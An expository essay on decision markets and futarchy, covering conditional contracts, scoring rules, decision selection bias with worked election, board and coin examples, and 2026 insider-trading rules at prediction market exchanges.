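# Decision markets and forecasts conditional on chosen actions

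## How a decision market works

A decision market is a set of markets, one for each action open to a decision maker, in which people bet on how things will turn out if the decision maker takes that action. The decision maker uses the prices as forecasts to choose among the actions. For example, a company that wants to open a shop could let its staff bet on the revenue of a shop in each candidate town, then build where the price is highest. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the idea in 1996. Computer scientists who design payment schemes for forecasters, decision theorists and a few companies have since worked on it, and some crypto organisations use such markets to decide on their members' proposals.

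Forecasting in a decision market is harder than ordinary forecasting because the forecasts affect which of them anyone can check. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but if low bets on one town lead the company to build in another, nobody learns what the shop in the first town would have earned.

### Reading a price as a probability

A decision market is built from prediction markets, which trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The simplest contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, starts with a bank that sells contracts in pairs. For $1, the buyer gets one contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win an election and another that pays $1 if they don't. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and the buyer can sell either contract.

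Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Democrats win and trades at $0.70. Someone who gives them a 75% chance expects to profit by buying it, and someone who gives them 60% expects to profit by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody with money left to stake thinks it is wrong enough to be worth correcting. If it settles at $0.70, then 70% is, in that sense, the traders' consensus. Markets can also forecast quantities. If x is the party's share of the vote, a contract that pays $x should trade at the traders' average expectation of x.

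Reading a contract's price as a probability assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whichever way the event goes. But a trader who would lose her job under a Democratic government might overpay for a contract that pays out if the Democrats win, because it insures her against that loss. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note caveats of this sort and add that researchers do not regard them as critical for typical uses.

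The 2007 revision of Hanson's paper collects evidence on how accurate markets are. Betting markets came closer than major national polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 cases. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight, and orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts. The polling result is less impressive than it looks because, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) points out in *Questions about Futarchy*, polls measure current opinion and are not forecasts, and eight printer forecasts are a very small sample.

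The record has at least a plausible explanation. Researchers who studied election markets found that traders overall leaned towards the candidate they liked. The traders who posted the offers that others accepted were much less biased, invested twice as much and made one sixth as many errors. A market gives such traders more influence over the price than a poll would give them over its result.

### Scoring rules and automated market makers

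Hanson observes in *Issues In Information Market Design* that if everyone knows only one person has information about a question, nobody will accept her offers, so the price never reflects what she knows. A sponsor who wants the forecast can solve this by paying for it, using a method from an older literature on rewarding a single forecaster.

A scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster based on her report and the eventual outcome. The rule is proper if reporting her true beliefs maximizes her expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected payment. The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic, or Brier, rule. In one common form for a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who reports probability r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not.

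A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports 0.7 earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she exaggerates to 0.9, she earns 0.99 or 0.19, and the average drops to 0.75. Hedging at 0.5 also averages 0.75. Reporting r while believing p lowers her average payment by (r − p)², so every misreport loses something, though a small one loses very little. Under a rule that paid r if the event happened and 1 − r if it didn't, she would average 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1, so she would earn more by exaggerating.

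All this assumes a forecaster who cares only about her average payment and has no other interest in the outcome.

Hanson's market scoring rule extends the scheme to many forecasters. There is one public forecast at any time, and anyone may replace it with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Say the public forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.75 under the quadratic rule whether or not the event happens. The forecaster above moves it to 0.7. She will gain 0.16 if the event happens and lose 0.24 if it doesn't, an average gain of 0.04 by her own estimate. In total, the sponsor pays the score of the last forecast minus the score of the opening one, because the scores in between cancel. With an opening forecast of 0.5, the sponsor pays at most 0.25, however many people take part.

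Most people find buying and selling more natural than submitting probabilities, so designers usually build the scoring rule into an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as it sells. Under the logarithmic version that Hanson gives in *Conditional Markets*, the price of outcome i is exp(λsᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λsₖ), where sᵢ is the number of contracts on outcome i that the program has sold and λ sets how quickly prices move. With λ = 0.01 and no sales, "yes" and "no" each cost $0.50. A trader who buys 85 "yes" contracts raises their price to about $0.70 and pays roughly $51, since the first contracts cost about $0.50 each and the last ones nearly $0.70. The sponsor can lose at most about $69 in this market.

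Wang and Pfeiffer cite a proof by Chen and Vaughan that every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching market maker of this kind, so a trader who moves the price gets the same net payoff as a forecaster who submits the corresponding forecast. Trading has the practical advantage that traders pay when they buy, so the sponsor never has to collect money from a losing forecaster.

### A conditional contract from purchase to refund

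A conditional contract is a bet that is cancelled if a stated condition isn't met. Suppose a company will open one shop, in either Arcadia or Boston, and starts a market for each town. A Boston share will pay one point for every thousand dollars of the Boston shop's first-year revenue. If the company doesn't open in Boston, all trades in Boston shares are void. Arcadia shares work the same way. After a few weeks of trading, Arcadia shares are priced at 80 points and Boston shares at 120.

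An employee who expects a Boston shop to earn 130 buys one Boston share at 120. If the company opens in Boston and the shop earns 126, she receives 126 points and gains 6, because the price was too low even though her estimate was too high. If the shop earns 110, she loses 10. If the company opens in Arcadia instead, the exchange reverses the trade by returning her 120 points and the seller's share, so neither of them gains or loses anything.

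When she decides whether to buy, she can ignore every scenario in which the company chooses Arcadia, because her profit there is zero whatever she pays. If q is the chance that the company chooses Boston, her expected profit is q × (130 − 120). So q affects how much she expects to make, but not whether she should buy or sell. The price therefore settles at the revenue that traders expect given that the company opens in Boston, written E[revenue | Boston].

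The size of q still affects how much effort the bet deserves. She expects to gain six points at q = 0.6 but only a fifth of a point at q = 0.02, which would hardly justify an hour's research into Boston rents. Hanson concedes that traders profit little by supporting unlikely proposals. The price of an unlikely action should therefore usually carry less weight than the price of the favourite.

In *Policy Markets*, Hanson showed how to avoid the paperwork of reversing trades by trading contracts that cover two events at once. His futarchy paper gives the example of Hillary Clinton as a possible Democratic nominee in 2008. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Clinton is the nominee trades at $0.50, and a contract that pays $1 if she is the nominee and the Democrats win trades at $0.30. Dividing the second price by the first gives 0.60, the traders' estimate of the probability that the Democrats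 win if Clinton is nominated. This is the definition of conditional probability, P(Y|A) = P(Y and A) / P(A), with prices in place of probabilities.

The two methods also produce the same bet. A trader can buy one joint contract for $0.30 and pay for it by selling six tenths of a "Clinton" contract, which brings in $0.30. Her position then matches a called-off bet at $0.60 in every case:

| Outcome | Called-off bet bought at $0.60 | One joint contract bought, 0.6 of a "Clinton" contract sold |
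|---|---|---|
| Clinton is nominee, Democrats win | gains $0.40 | receives $1.00, owes $0.60: gains $0.40 |
| Clinton is nominee, Democrats lose | loses $0.60 | receives nothing, owes $0.60: loses $0.60 |
| Someone else is nominee | refund, no gain or loss | receives nothing, owes nothing |

In the shop example, a contract that pays one point if the company chooses Boston might trade at 0.6, and one that pays the Boston revenue if the company chooses Boston might trade at 72. The ratio is again 120. The joint contracts also let a trader use the same money in both markets at once. Just as the bank can split $1 into "Democrats win" and "Democrats lose", it can split one point into "one point if Boston" and "one point if Arcadia". She can then stake the first in the Boston market and the second in the Arcadia market.

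### From prices to a choice

A decision market can be advisory or binding. In an advisory market, the managers look at the prices, here 80 and 120, and then do as they think best. In a binding market, a decision rule announced beforehand determines the action from the prices, and the managers have no further say. The obvious decision rule is to take the action with the highest price, which here is Boston. Wang and Pfeiffer call this the MAX rule. A decision rule can also involve a lottery, for example by taking the highest-priced action most of the time and each of the others occasionally.

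Market prices fluctuate, so a workable rule needs some protection against acting on a chance difference. Hanson gives the example of an invented company, OldTek, whose charter ties the chief executive's job to two markets in its shares. Trades in one market stand only if the board dismisses him by the end of the quarter, and trades in the other only if it keeps him. The board must dismiss him if the price in the dismissal market is "clearly" higher. Hanson suggests this could mean that the best offer to buy in the dismissal market was above the best offer to sell in the other for 90% of the quarter's last week.

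He sketches a similar scheme for a central bank, with weekly markets on a score built from growth, unemployment and inflation. Traders would bet on what the score would be if the bank raised interest rates, lowered them or left them unchanged. The bank would change rates only when the price for that change stayed above the price for leaving them unchanged.

### Two meanings of "if we do this"

The phrase "the outcome if the company opens in Boston" is ambiguous, which can be illustrated with an umbrella. Suppose a man carries an umbrella on 30 of 100 days, and it rains on 24 of those 30. It rains on 7 of the 70 days when he leaves it at home. The conditional probability P(Y|A) is the chance of an outcome Y once we learn that A happened. Here, the chance of rain given that he is carrying his umbrella is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

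The interventional probability P(Y|do(A)) is the chance of Y if someone brings A about from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. If someone makes the man carry an umbrella every morning, it will still rain on about 31 days in 100, so P(rain | do(umbrella)) is 31%. He normally carries an umbrella because he has seen the sky, and making him carry one doesn't change the weather.

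If the exchange calls off a bet on rain unless the man carries his umbrella, the bet should trade near $0.80, because only the days when he chose to take it count. That price is a good forecast, but a farmer who wants rain would be wrong to hand out umbrellas because of it.

Someone choosing an action wants the interventional probability, but a conditional contract pays according to the conditional probability. The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* similarly distinguishes welfare conditional on a policy's approval from welfare caused by the approval. In the shop example, the two probabilities are equal if the company's reasons for choosing Boston contain no information about Boston revenue that the traders lack. When the choice depends on information not yet in the price, the two probabilities can differ, and the difference is called decision selection bias.

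### From policy markets to futarchy

*My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026) describes decision markets as a combination of two ideas. Economists had long known that speculative markets gather scattered information well, and decision theorists had long known that information is valuable mainly because it improves particular decisions. Hanson had been writing about betting on public questions since around 1988. In about 1996, while studying social science at Caltech, he concluded that markets would add the most value by estimating outcomes given specific choices.

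Hanson posted the idea on April 25, 1996, in *Policy Markets*. His example was a pair of bets on whether the United States would go to war, one called off unless voters re-elected Bill Clinton and the other called off if they did. The difference between the two prices would show whether traders thought war more or less likely under Clinton. "Decision Markets" appeared in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 1999, and in a talk that October Hanson applied the idea to policy advice, using the expected crime rate given gun control as an example. His futarchy paper began as a working paper in 2000, and the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published it in 2013. Hanson recalls that people interested in prediction markets mostly lost interest when he pitched them decision markets, because they wanted to bet on topics in the news.

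Futarchy applies the mechanism to a whole government under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Citizens still elect representatives, but only to define a measure of national welfare and oversee the agencies that calculate it afterwards. Hanson calls the measure GDP+. His simplest version averages the square root of GDP over all future years, discounted at a few percent a year. Because of the square root, an extra dollar of output counts for less the richer the country is. More elaborate versions could include lifespan, leisure, the environment or happiness, or could weigh the incomes of different groups separately.

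Someone then proposes a policy, probably for a fee, and traders buy and sell an asset whose payout is proportional to GDP+. So that holders do not lose money by waiting, the payout comes in units of something that grows, such as shares in a stock index fund. If the agencies eventually declare a GDP+ of 0.127, each asset pays 0.127 of a fund share. The asset trades in two markets. Trades in one stand only if the policy becomes law, and trades in the other only if it does not. Suppose the price is 0.131 with the policy and 0.127 without it. If the market rules treat that as a clear difference, the policy becomes law immediately, without a vote in the legislature.

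Hanson adds several safeguards. Courts can strike down policies that violate constitutional rights. In case elected representatives have made a mistake in defining welfare, traders in another market bet on welfare as the law will define it a year later, and a clearly unfavourable price there vetoes the policy. As an example of a clear price difference, he suggests a gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The initial rule can be very cautious because traders can use it to approve looser ones. If it required price gaps to last a year, then after a year traders could approve a rule that requires only a week.

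### Hanson's case for it

The argument rests on three premises: democracies fail largely because they do not combine information that people already have, speculative markets are the best institution known for combining it, and people can tell after the fact whether a nation is rich and content or poor and miserable.

Hanson supports the claim about democracies with surveys in which only 29% of American adults could name their congressman, and with lasting gaps between experts and the public on matters such as trade. He also points to the huge differences in growth between countries, which he partly attributes to policies that experts at the time knew to be bad. He doubts that giving experts an official advisory role would help, because governments have often consulted academics to justify what they had already decided. A market pays anyone who corrects an error and takes money from people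 who are confident and wrong. Hanson also stresses in *Futarchy* that the scheme is neutral between ideologies, since voters might choose goals that lead traders to approve anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state.

He also appeals to his fellow economists' consistency. They happily recommend a policy when statistical studies suggest that it raises GDP. Traders can read those studies too, and if they disagree with them, they probably have a reason. So an economist who would act on the studies should also be willing to act on the market price.

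The evidence that markets are the best institution for forecasting the effects of laws is weak. Traders in the printer, orange juice and election comparisons were forecasting events that their prices did not decide, so their successes do not show that traders can forecast what a law will do. Hanson acknowledges that no study had compared speculative markets directly with academic institutions, and he offers neither a formal model nor a statistical analysis. He defends the proposal with an engineer's reasoning that a concept with a 5% chance of success is worth pursuing if success would return thirty times the cost of trying. This calculation omits the damage a failed form of government could do, but he partly makes up for that by proposing to start with laboratory experiments, then move to companies, then single agencies, and only then a nation.

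### The trouble with measuring welfare

Most practical objections to futarchy concern the measure that settles the bets. One is that interested parties would have strong reasons to corrupt a number on which every law depends. Hanson brings up the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and so made a few enormous ones. He replies that rich countries already keep GDP statistics tolerably honest, and that several agencies could measure welfare separately, with the median as the official figure.

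Another objection applies even if all traders are honest. Traders look for policies that raise measured welfare, and a policy can do that either by making people better off or by widening the gap between measured and actual welfare. The more policies the rule considers, the more of the second kind it will find. Hanson replies that companies face the same problem when they reward managers on imperfect targets, and that they usually cope. This reply seems hasty, because a board that notices a manager gaming his targets can overrule him the same day, whereas futarchy enacts policies automatically based on market prices and leaves correction to a market veto or a slow vote on the definition of welfare.

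The welfare measure in a decision market can include rough scores for values that are hard to measure, such as beauty or comfort, with little loss. One such score could be the median ranking of city centres by several independent commissions. Noisy measures do cause trouble in schools, where paying teachers by test results risks making them neglect everything else, because teachers dislike risk and their effort is partly hidden. Both problems are absent, at least approximately, when traders forecast a noisy number.

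Representatives could also slip policies into the definition of welfare. If they want a particular road, they can add a large welfare bonus for building it, and traders will forecast that the road raises welfare. Hanson would let courts reject such definitions, and he points out that the worst case is a return to something like ordinary democracy.

Nobody could settle bets on average welfare over all future years, because the average would never be complete. Hanson suggests counting the next twenty years and then adding welfare as the law defines it at that point. Even then, a trader who corrects a 10% error in a price that settles in twenty years earns only about half a percent a year for doing so, on top of the return on the fund shares. She can sell earlier if other traders come to agree with her, but they may not.

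Finally, no one can collect on a bet after a catastrophe that destroys the market itself, so prices don't reflect a policy's effect on the chance of such a catastrophe. If this bias turns out to be large, Hanson proposes adding to the welfare measure an estimate of the risks of destruction that the country has run and survived. This is an odd addition to a measure meant to settle bets after the fact, because nobody could check the estimate against an outcome.

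## When the decision maker knows something the traders do not

Decision selection bias can make a conditional price favor the wrong action even if everyone agrees on how to measure success and every trader is honest. It arises most easily in an advisory market, because a person or event outside the market determines which action occurs. If that person knows something the traders don't, or learns it before choosing, the price reflects both the action's expected effect and what the choice would reveal about that information.

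### An election and a nuclear threat

Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, built an example in which everyone agrees that the choice has no effect at all. It is October 2016, and Americans are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Kim Jong-un hates Clinton and talks about a nuclear strike on an American city, so voters set up a market to find out whether electing her would make a strike more likely. Meanwhile, a rebel who would be unlikely to use the weapons may overthrow Kim. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and every trader knows the list:

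| State | Kim overthrown? | Winner, if nobody intervenes | Nuclear attack, whoever wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

If someone intervened to make Clinton president in all seven states, an attack would follow in two of them, states 1 and 3, so P(attack | do(Clinton)) is 2/7. P(attack | do(Bush)) is also 2/7.

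The market gives different numbers. A contract that pays if Clinton wins and an attack follows pays only in state 1, so its price should be 1/7 of the payout. Clinton wins in three of the seven states, so the conditional probability of an attack is 1/7 divided by 3/7, or 1/3. For Bush, it is 1/7 divided by 4/7, or 1/4. Called-off bets would settle at the same two numbers. A voter who thought these numbers showed the effect of electing each candidate would choose Bush to cut the risk of an attack from 33% to 25%, but her choice would not reduce the risk. She needs 2/7, the probability of an attack if she and her fellow voters changed the result and left everything else alone.

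The two market prices differ because the election result is evidence about whether Kim is still in power. Clinton wins in half of the states where Kim survives and in only a third of those where he falls, so her victory raises the chance that he is still in power from 4/7 to 2/3, while a Bush victory lowers it to 1/2. Kim attacks in half of the states where he survives, whoever wins, so the market prices are half of these chances, 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and it is why they don't conclude that a vitamin prolongs life just because the people who take it live longer.

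In this example, the voters know more than the traders only because the trading happens before the rebellion has succeeded or failed, and the vote comes after. One commenter objected that if traders knew Kim's fate before the election, the two prices would be equal, at 1/2 if he survived and zero if he fell. Anders_H replied that he had chosen a single common cause to keep the example simple, and that in real elections people won't agree on what the common causes are.

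He also considered correcting for the common cause by running separate markets for each possibility. The chance of an attack under Clinton is zero if Kim falls and 1/2 if he survives, so weighting by the chances of each gives 0 × 3/7 + 1/2 × 4/7 = 2/7, which is right. But ten yes-or-no causes would need 1,024 markets for each candidate, and almost all would end in refunds. Another commenter, who had published on the mathematics of causation, replied that the number need not grow so fast if the causes are only sparsely connected, but conceded that how to ask traders for the right quantities was probably an open problem.

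### A board that knows more than the traders

Hanson's example is a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. He has used it in talks since at least 2002 and explains it in the essay *Decision Selection Bias*. One axis of a graph shows the share value if the board dismisses the chief executive, and the other shows the share value if it keeps him. Traders know only that the true values lie somewhere inside an oval on this graph, with every point equally likely. Their best estimate is the centre of the oval, where the shares are worth more if the board dismisses him.

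The board knows the exact point in the oval and does whatever is better there. Trades in the "dismiss" market therefore stand only if the point lies in the part of the oval where dismissal is better, so the "dismiss" price is the average share value over that part. The "keep" price is the average over the rest. Hanson plots these two prices as an "apparent center", which favours keeping over dismissal.

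Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses the chief executive. If it keeps him, they will be worth $130 if his secret new product works and $60 if it doesn't, with equal chances. The shares would be worth $95 on average if he stayed, so traders with no further information should favour dismissal. But the board knows whether the product works and will keep him only if it does. Traders who realise this should pay $130 for shares in the "keep" market and $100 in the "dismiss" market, which reverses the ranking.

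This board knows everything, so it doesn't need the market and makes no mistake. The prices do mislead a shareholder who relies on them and campaigns to keep the chief executive. Most real boards know some things and want to learn others from traders. Such a board would first have to work out how much of the $130 reflects the traders' guess about what the board knows, and it can't do that from the price alone.

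Hanson says he designed the oval as a worst case by giving the board perfect knowledge and picking an unfavourable correlation between the two values. He bases his claim that the problem is "rare overall" on further drawings with other correlations. He offers no data on actual boards or governments, so the claim depends on how closely their decisions resemble his drawings.

There is some reason to doubt that the bias leaves the order of the options intact in practice. In the two-point example, the order flips because traders are much less sure about one action than about the other, which is normal when one option is to carry on as before. Traders know a sitting chief executive's record but can only guess at how an unnamed successor would perform. In that case, the bias would tend to favour the successor. Even a bias that leaves the order intact can matter, because a board that must pay a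 large severance package needs to know how much the company would gain from a dismissal.

### Falling prices and hidden motives

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight applies the argument to Tesla in the 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In this hypothetical, Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, is thinking of firing Elon Musk. She sets up two markets in Tesla's share price, one that is void unless the board fires him and another that is void unless he stays. The price is lower in the first.

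One possible explanation is reverse causation. Traders may expect a low price alongside a firing because boards fire chief executives after prices fall. This is fairly easy to deal with if the decision comes before the price is measured. If the bets depend on whether the board fires Musk next week and pay according to the share price in six months, a slump after next week can't have caused the firing.

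Hidden motives are harder to deal with. Suppose Musk is a slightly poor chief executive and his replacement would be a little better. Suppose also that Denholm is rumoured to hate him and want to ruin him, perhaps by wrecking Tesla to destroy his fortune. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the shares will be worth $300 under Musk and $310 under his replacement, and a vengeful chair would reduce either value by $100. Traders think there is a 10% chance that the rumour is true. If it is true, she will certainly fire him, and if it is false, there is a 10% chance that she will. The chance of a firing is then 19%, and in more than half of those cases the rumour is true. The price if she fires him should be about $257, and the price if he stays should be $300, because she would keep him only if the rumour were false.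 Firing him would add $10 to the value of the shares whether or not the rumour is true, but the price if she fires him is about $43 lower than the price if he stays.

The same ambiguity affects markets that people have run. Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discusses a play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Other prices put the chance of a declaration at 5% and of a launch at 6%. The chance of both was therefore 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9%. That leaves 5.1% for a launch without a declaration, and dividing by the 95% chance of no declaration gives about a 5.4% chance of a launch if NATO did not declare a no-fly zone. At these prices, a launch was more than three times as likely with the no-fly zone as without it.

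The natural reading of the prices is that a no-fly zone might lead NATO and Russian planes to clash. But traders could have produced the same prices if they thought the zone itself was harmless and took its declaration as a sign that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to send tanks too. Dynomight thinks the natural reading is probably right, but that is a judgement about the war, and the prices don't support one reading over the other.

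### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson acknowledges the bias but disagrees about how hard it is to avoid. In a 2013 passage that Dynomight quotes, he wrote that prices in advisory markets "can be seriously distorted" when decision makers might know things that traders do not. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* attributes the bias to information that may influence the choice and appears after prices form but before someone makes the choice. If no such information appears in that interval, the bias disappears.

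He has been proposing ways to break this sequence for more than twenty years. One is to allow trading by people who have access to the decision maker's information. Another is to announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, so that traders need not fear that later news will affect it. In his 2002 slides, he also suggested that the decision maker use only the prices from just before the decision.

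Using late prices works well in the nuclear example. If traders learn Kim's fate before the election, the last prices are equal, and voters can see that their choice doesn't matter. If the decision date is announced, traders know which prices are the last ones. Otherwise, anyone trading today must allow for everything the decision maker might learn before some unknown date.

Some of Hanson's proposals fall short of this standard. According to notes of a 2014 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he would create markets in Fortune 500 share prices if he had the money, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. A trader at the start of that quarter has to allow for three months of lawsuits, sales figures and private conversations. The condition also covers chief executives who fall ill or take a better job, so the price would reflect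 many departures that no board had chosen. Making the bets depend on a board vote on a fixed date would remove most of these problems.

Even with a fixed date, someone has to decide how long to measure prices. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends a short, known period, with extra payments to informed traders just before it so that they reveal anything they have been holding back. This conflicts with Hanson's advice in his futarchy paper to average prices over two consecutive weeks so that a chance movement doesn't decide the outcome. News can arrive on any day of those two weeks. A board concerned about both chance movements and news could run the long market first for a rough answer and then rely on prices from the last few hours, though a few hours of thin trading may not produce a reliable price.

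A human board also learns things in its own meeting. For example, one director may mention a complaint that the others hadn't heard about. If trading stops when the meeting starts, the vote reflects information that no trader had. The board could discuss the matter first, publish what it can, reopen trading for an hour and then vote, which is practical for a dismissal but probably not for a decision to go to war.

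If the decision maker doesn't know when she will want to decide, Hanson suggests splitting the choice into a series of decisions, with a new market just before each one and "wait" as one of the options. A board could ask each month whether to dismiss the chief executive now or wait. Each set of prices would then cover only a choice that the board was about to make. But this requires a long series of markets in which most bets on dismissal would be refunded, so few traders would bother to research them.

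None of these timing rules helps with the Tesla example, because Denholm has her motive before trading opens and does not intend to announce it. Hanson relies on insiders for secrets of that kind.

### Letting insiders trade

Suppose the company in the two-point example allows its engineers to trade, and one of them knows that the product has failed. Shares in the "keep" market trade at $130 when they should trade at $60. She can sell them, but her trades stand only if the board keeps the chief executive, and she knows that the board has seen the failure too. If there is a 1% chance that it will keep him, she expects to make about 70 cents a share. This gives her little reason to correct the price, and even less as the board becomes more certain to dismiss him. Insider trading therefore works best when the board is still undecided and will take the prices seriously. If the board has already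 decided, publishing what it knows is better, and Hanson lists that as an alternative.

Letting Denholm trade would be worse, because she could bet on a low share price after a firing, then fire Musk and wreck the company. Her bets would make the price more accurate by revealing her plan, but she would also profit from carrying it out.

On 23 March 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest American prediction market platforms, announced new restrictions on insider trading after two senators proposed a law that could have severely limited the industry (Sweet 2026, *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies*). Earlier that month, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these exchanges, had issued guidance on the subject. The guidance defined insider trading as the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty, according to a note by the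 law firm Venable, *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026).

Kalshi began automatically blocking political candidates from trading on their own campaigns, and athletes, staff and referees from trading on their own leagues. Polymarket went further, banning trades that use confidential information in breach of a duty, trades based on illegal tips, and trades by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect the outcome. The last ban matters most for decision markets because it applies even when the trader hasn't breached confidentiality. For example, a board member deciding a chief executive's future has influence over the share price that settles the bets.

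"You want them trading," Hanson said of insiders in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026), because the purpose of a market is to inform decisions. In April, prosecutors charged an American soldier who had helped plan the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro with using classified intelligence to bet $33,000 on it. The bet earned him roughly $400,000. Hanson didn't dispute that such a bet was an operational risk. He thinks organisations should be able to use contracts to protect their secrets, but the law shouldn't require everyone else to help them. He also argues that a law stopping officials from betting on these platforms would, to be consistent, have to stop them from speaking to the press too.

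The comparison with reporters works for an official who merely knows something, but not for one who makes the decision, because a newspaper's source doesn't usually get paid more if the policy goes badly. Macey and Enriques separate these cases in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026). According to the summary in Edelstein's *Guidance For Use Of Prediction Markets* (2026), they argue that people who obtain information lawfully should remain free to trade, and that the law should ban contracts that are open to manipulation. Under these rules the engineer could trade in a decision market, but the market itself might be banned, because somebody always controls whether the bets stand.

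Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner, told a forum in November that exchanges need to limit who can take part, including by restricting people who can influence an outcome, according to The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026). Katten's *Trading On Integrity* (2026) notes that the federal rule depends on a breach of duty or on fraud, and may not cover someone who profits from being able to influence an event. Some exchanges have written broader rules for that reason. A company that runs a private market for its own staff, as Ford has done, can choose its participants, but a public market on government policy would have to exclude many of the people whose knowledge Hanson wants the price to reflect.

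Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes six new Polymarket accounts that together made about $1.2 million by betting on an American strike on Iran in the hours before it happened on 28 February 2026. One account placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price still implied a 17% chance. If these traders were insiders, their knowledge reached the price very late, and someone consulting the market a day earlier would have missed it. They were also betting on whether the strike would happen, while a decision market needs information about what would follow from a strike, which a person with access to the plans may not know.

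Letting insiders trade can also drive other traders away. *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem* quotes Hanson accepting this in 2024. He would allow insiders to trade "even if that discourages other people from betting", because accurate prices are the priority. That is reasonable for a market meant only to forecast an event. A board, however, consults a decision market mainly to learn things its own insiders don't know, and it could miss that information if outside traders leave. It can keep more of them by subsidising the market through an automated market maker, which gives outsiders a chance to profit even if they sometimes lose to the company's own engineers.

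## When the market price itself makes the decision

One remedy for a chair's hidden motives is to let the market price make the decision. If a rule announced in advance dismisses the chief executive whenever the "dismiss" price is higher, Denholm's opinion of Musk no longer matters, and a dismissal is no longer evidence about her. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends this, arguing that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information that isn't in the prices.

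A binding market may not meet that condition, even though it uses only prices, because the rule applies to the final price. Someone who buys on Monday is betting on a decision that will depend on Friday's price, and traders may learn a good deal in between. The 2025 essay with the Tesla example uses coins to extend Dynomight's 2022 argument to binding markets.

### Bets that stand only if the coin looks good

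A trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, so she would pay about $0.40 for a contract that pays $1 on heads. The seller then adds a condition. After she buys, he will scan the coin with a laser and have a computer simulate millions of flips. If more than half land heads, he will flip the real coin and the bet will stand. Otherwise, he will refund her money.

She should now pay more than $0.50, even though her opinion of the coin hasn't changed. Say she thinks the coin's true chance of heads is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 60%, for an average of 40%. The bet stands only in the 60% case, so she breaks even at $0.60.

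Dynomight values the contract at E[max(b, 0.50)], where b is the true chance of heads, which comes to about $0.53 in this example. A commenter pointed out that this can't be right in general, because someone who buys a contract on a coin known to land heads 30% of the time always gets a refund and never profits. The formula gives the average return to someone who pays exactly $0.50. The break-even price is the average of b over the cases where the bet stands, E[b | b > 0.50], so the distortion is larger than Dynomight's formula implies.

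The next step replaces the scanner with a market. Many people trade the contract, and the bet stands only if the closing price is above $0.50. If other traders know anything about the coin, a high closing price is evidence that it favours heads, as a high scanner reading would be, but the effect is weaker than with the laser. Dynomight guessed in the comments that it would probably add less than ten cents to the $0.40. One reader doubted that any effect would remain once every trader reasoned this way. Dynomight replied by asking whether a trader wouldn't revise her estimate at least a little if she learned the closing price before betting.

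### The sure coin and the trick coin

A distortion that raised every price equally would do no harm, because the best action would still have the highest price. Dynomight's example with two coins shows that distortion can also change the order of the prices. A market for each coin runs for a week. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Without more information, A is the better choice.

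Suppose a trader is considering buying a B contract at price x, and the organiser will certainly flip B if it is an all-heads coin. If B is an all-tails coin, there is a chance c that other traders will find out and sell, causing B's market to end in refunds.

| What happens | Chance | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|
| B always lands heads | 0.59 | gains 1 − x |
| B always lands tails, and the market finds out | 0.41c | refund |
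| B always lands tails, and the market doesn't find out | 0.41(1 − c) | loses x |

Her average profit is 0.59(1 − x) − 0.41(1 − c)x. Setting this to zero gives the break-even price:

x = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c)

If nobody can find anything out, c is 0 and coin B's price is $0.59, the correct value. The price rises to $0.742 at c = 0.5 and $1 at c = 1. Coin A's price stays at $0.60 throughout, because nobody can learn anything new about it. B's price passes A's once c exceeds about 4%, so even a faint suspicion that other traders will discover the truth reverses the order.

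Buyers of B get a refund in some of the cases where B is bad and in none of the cases where it is good. Buyers of A get no such protection, because the market could not discover anything bad about A. The rule therefore favours whichever action traders know least about, provided they expect to learn more about it before the close.

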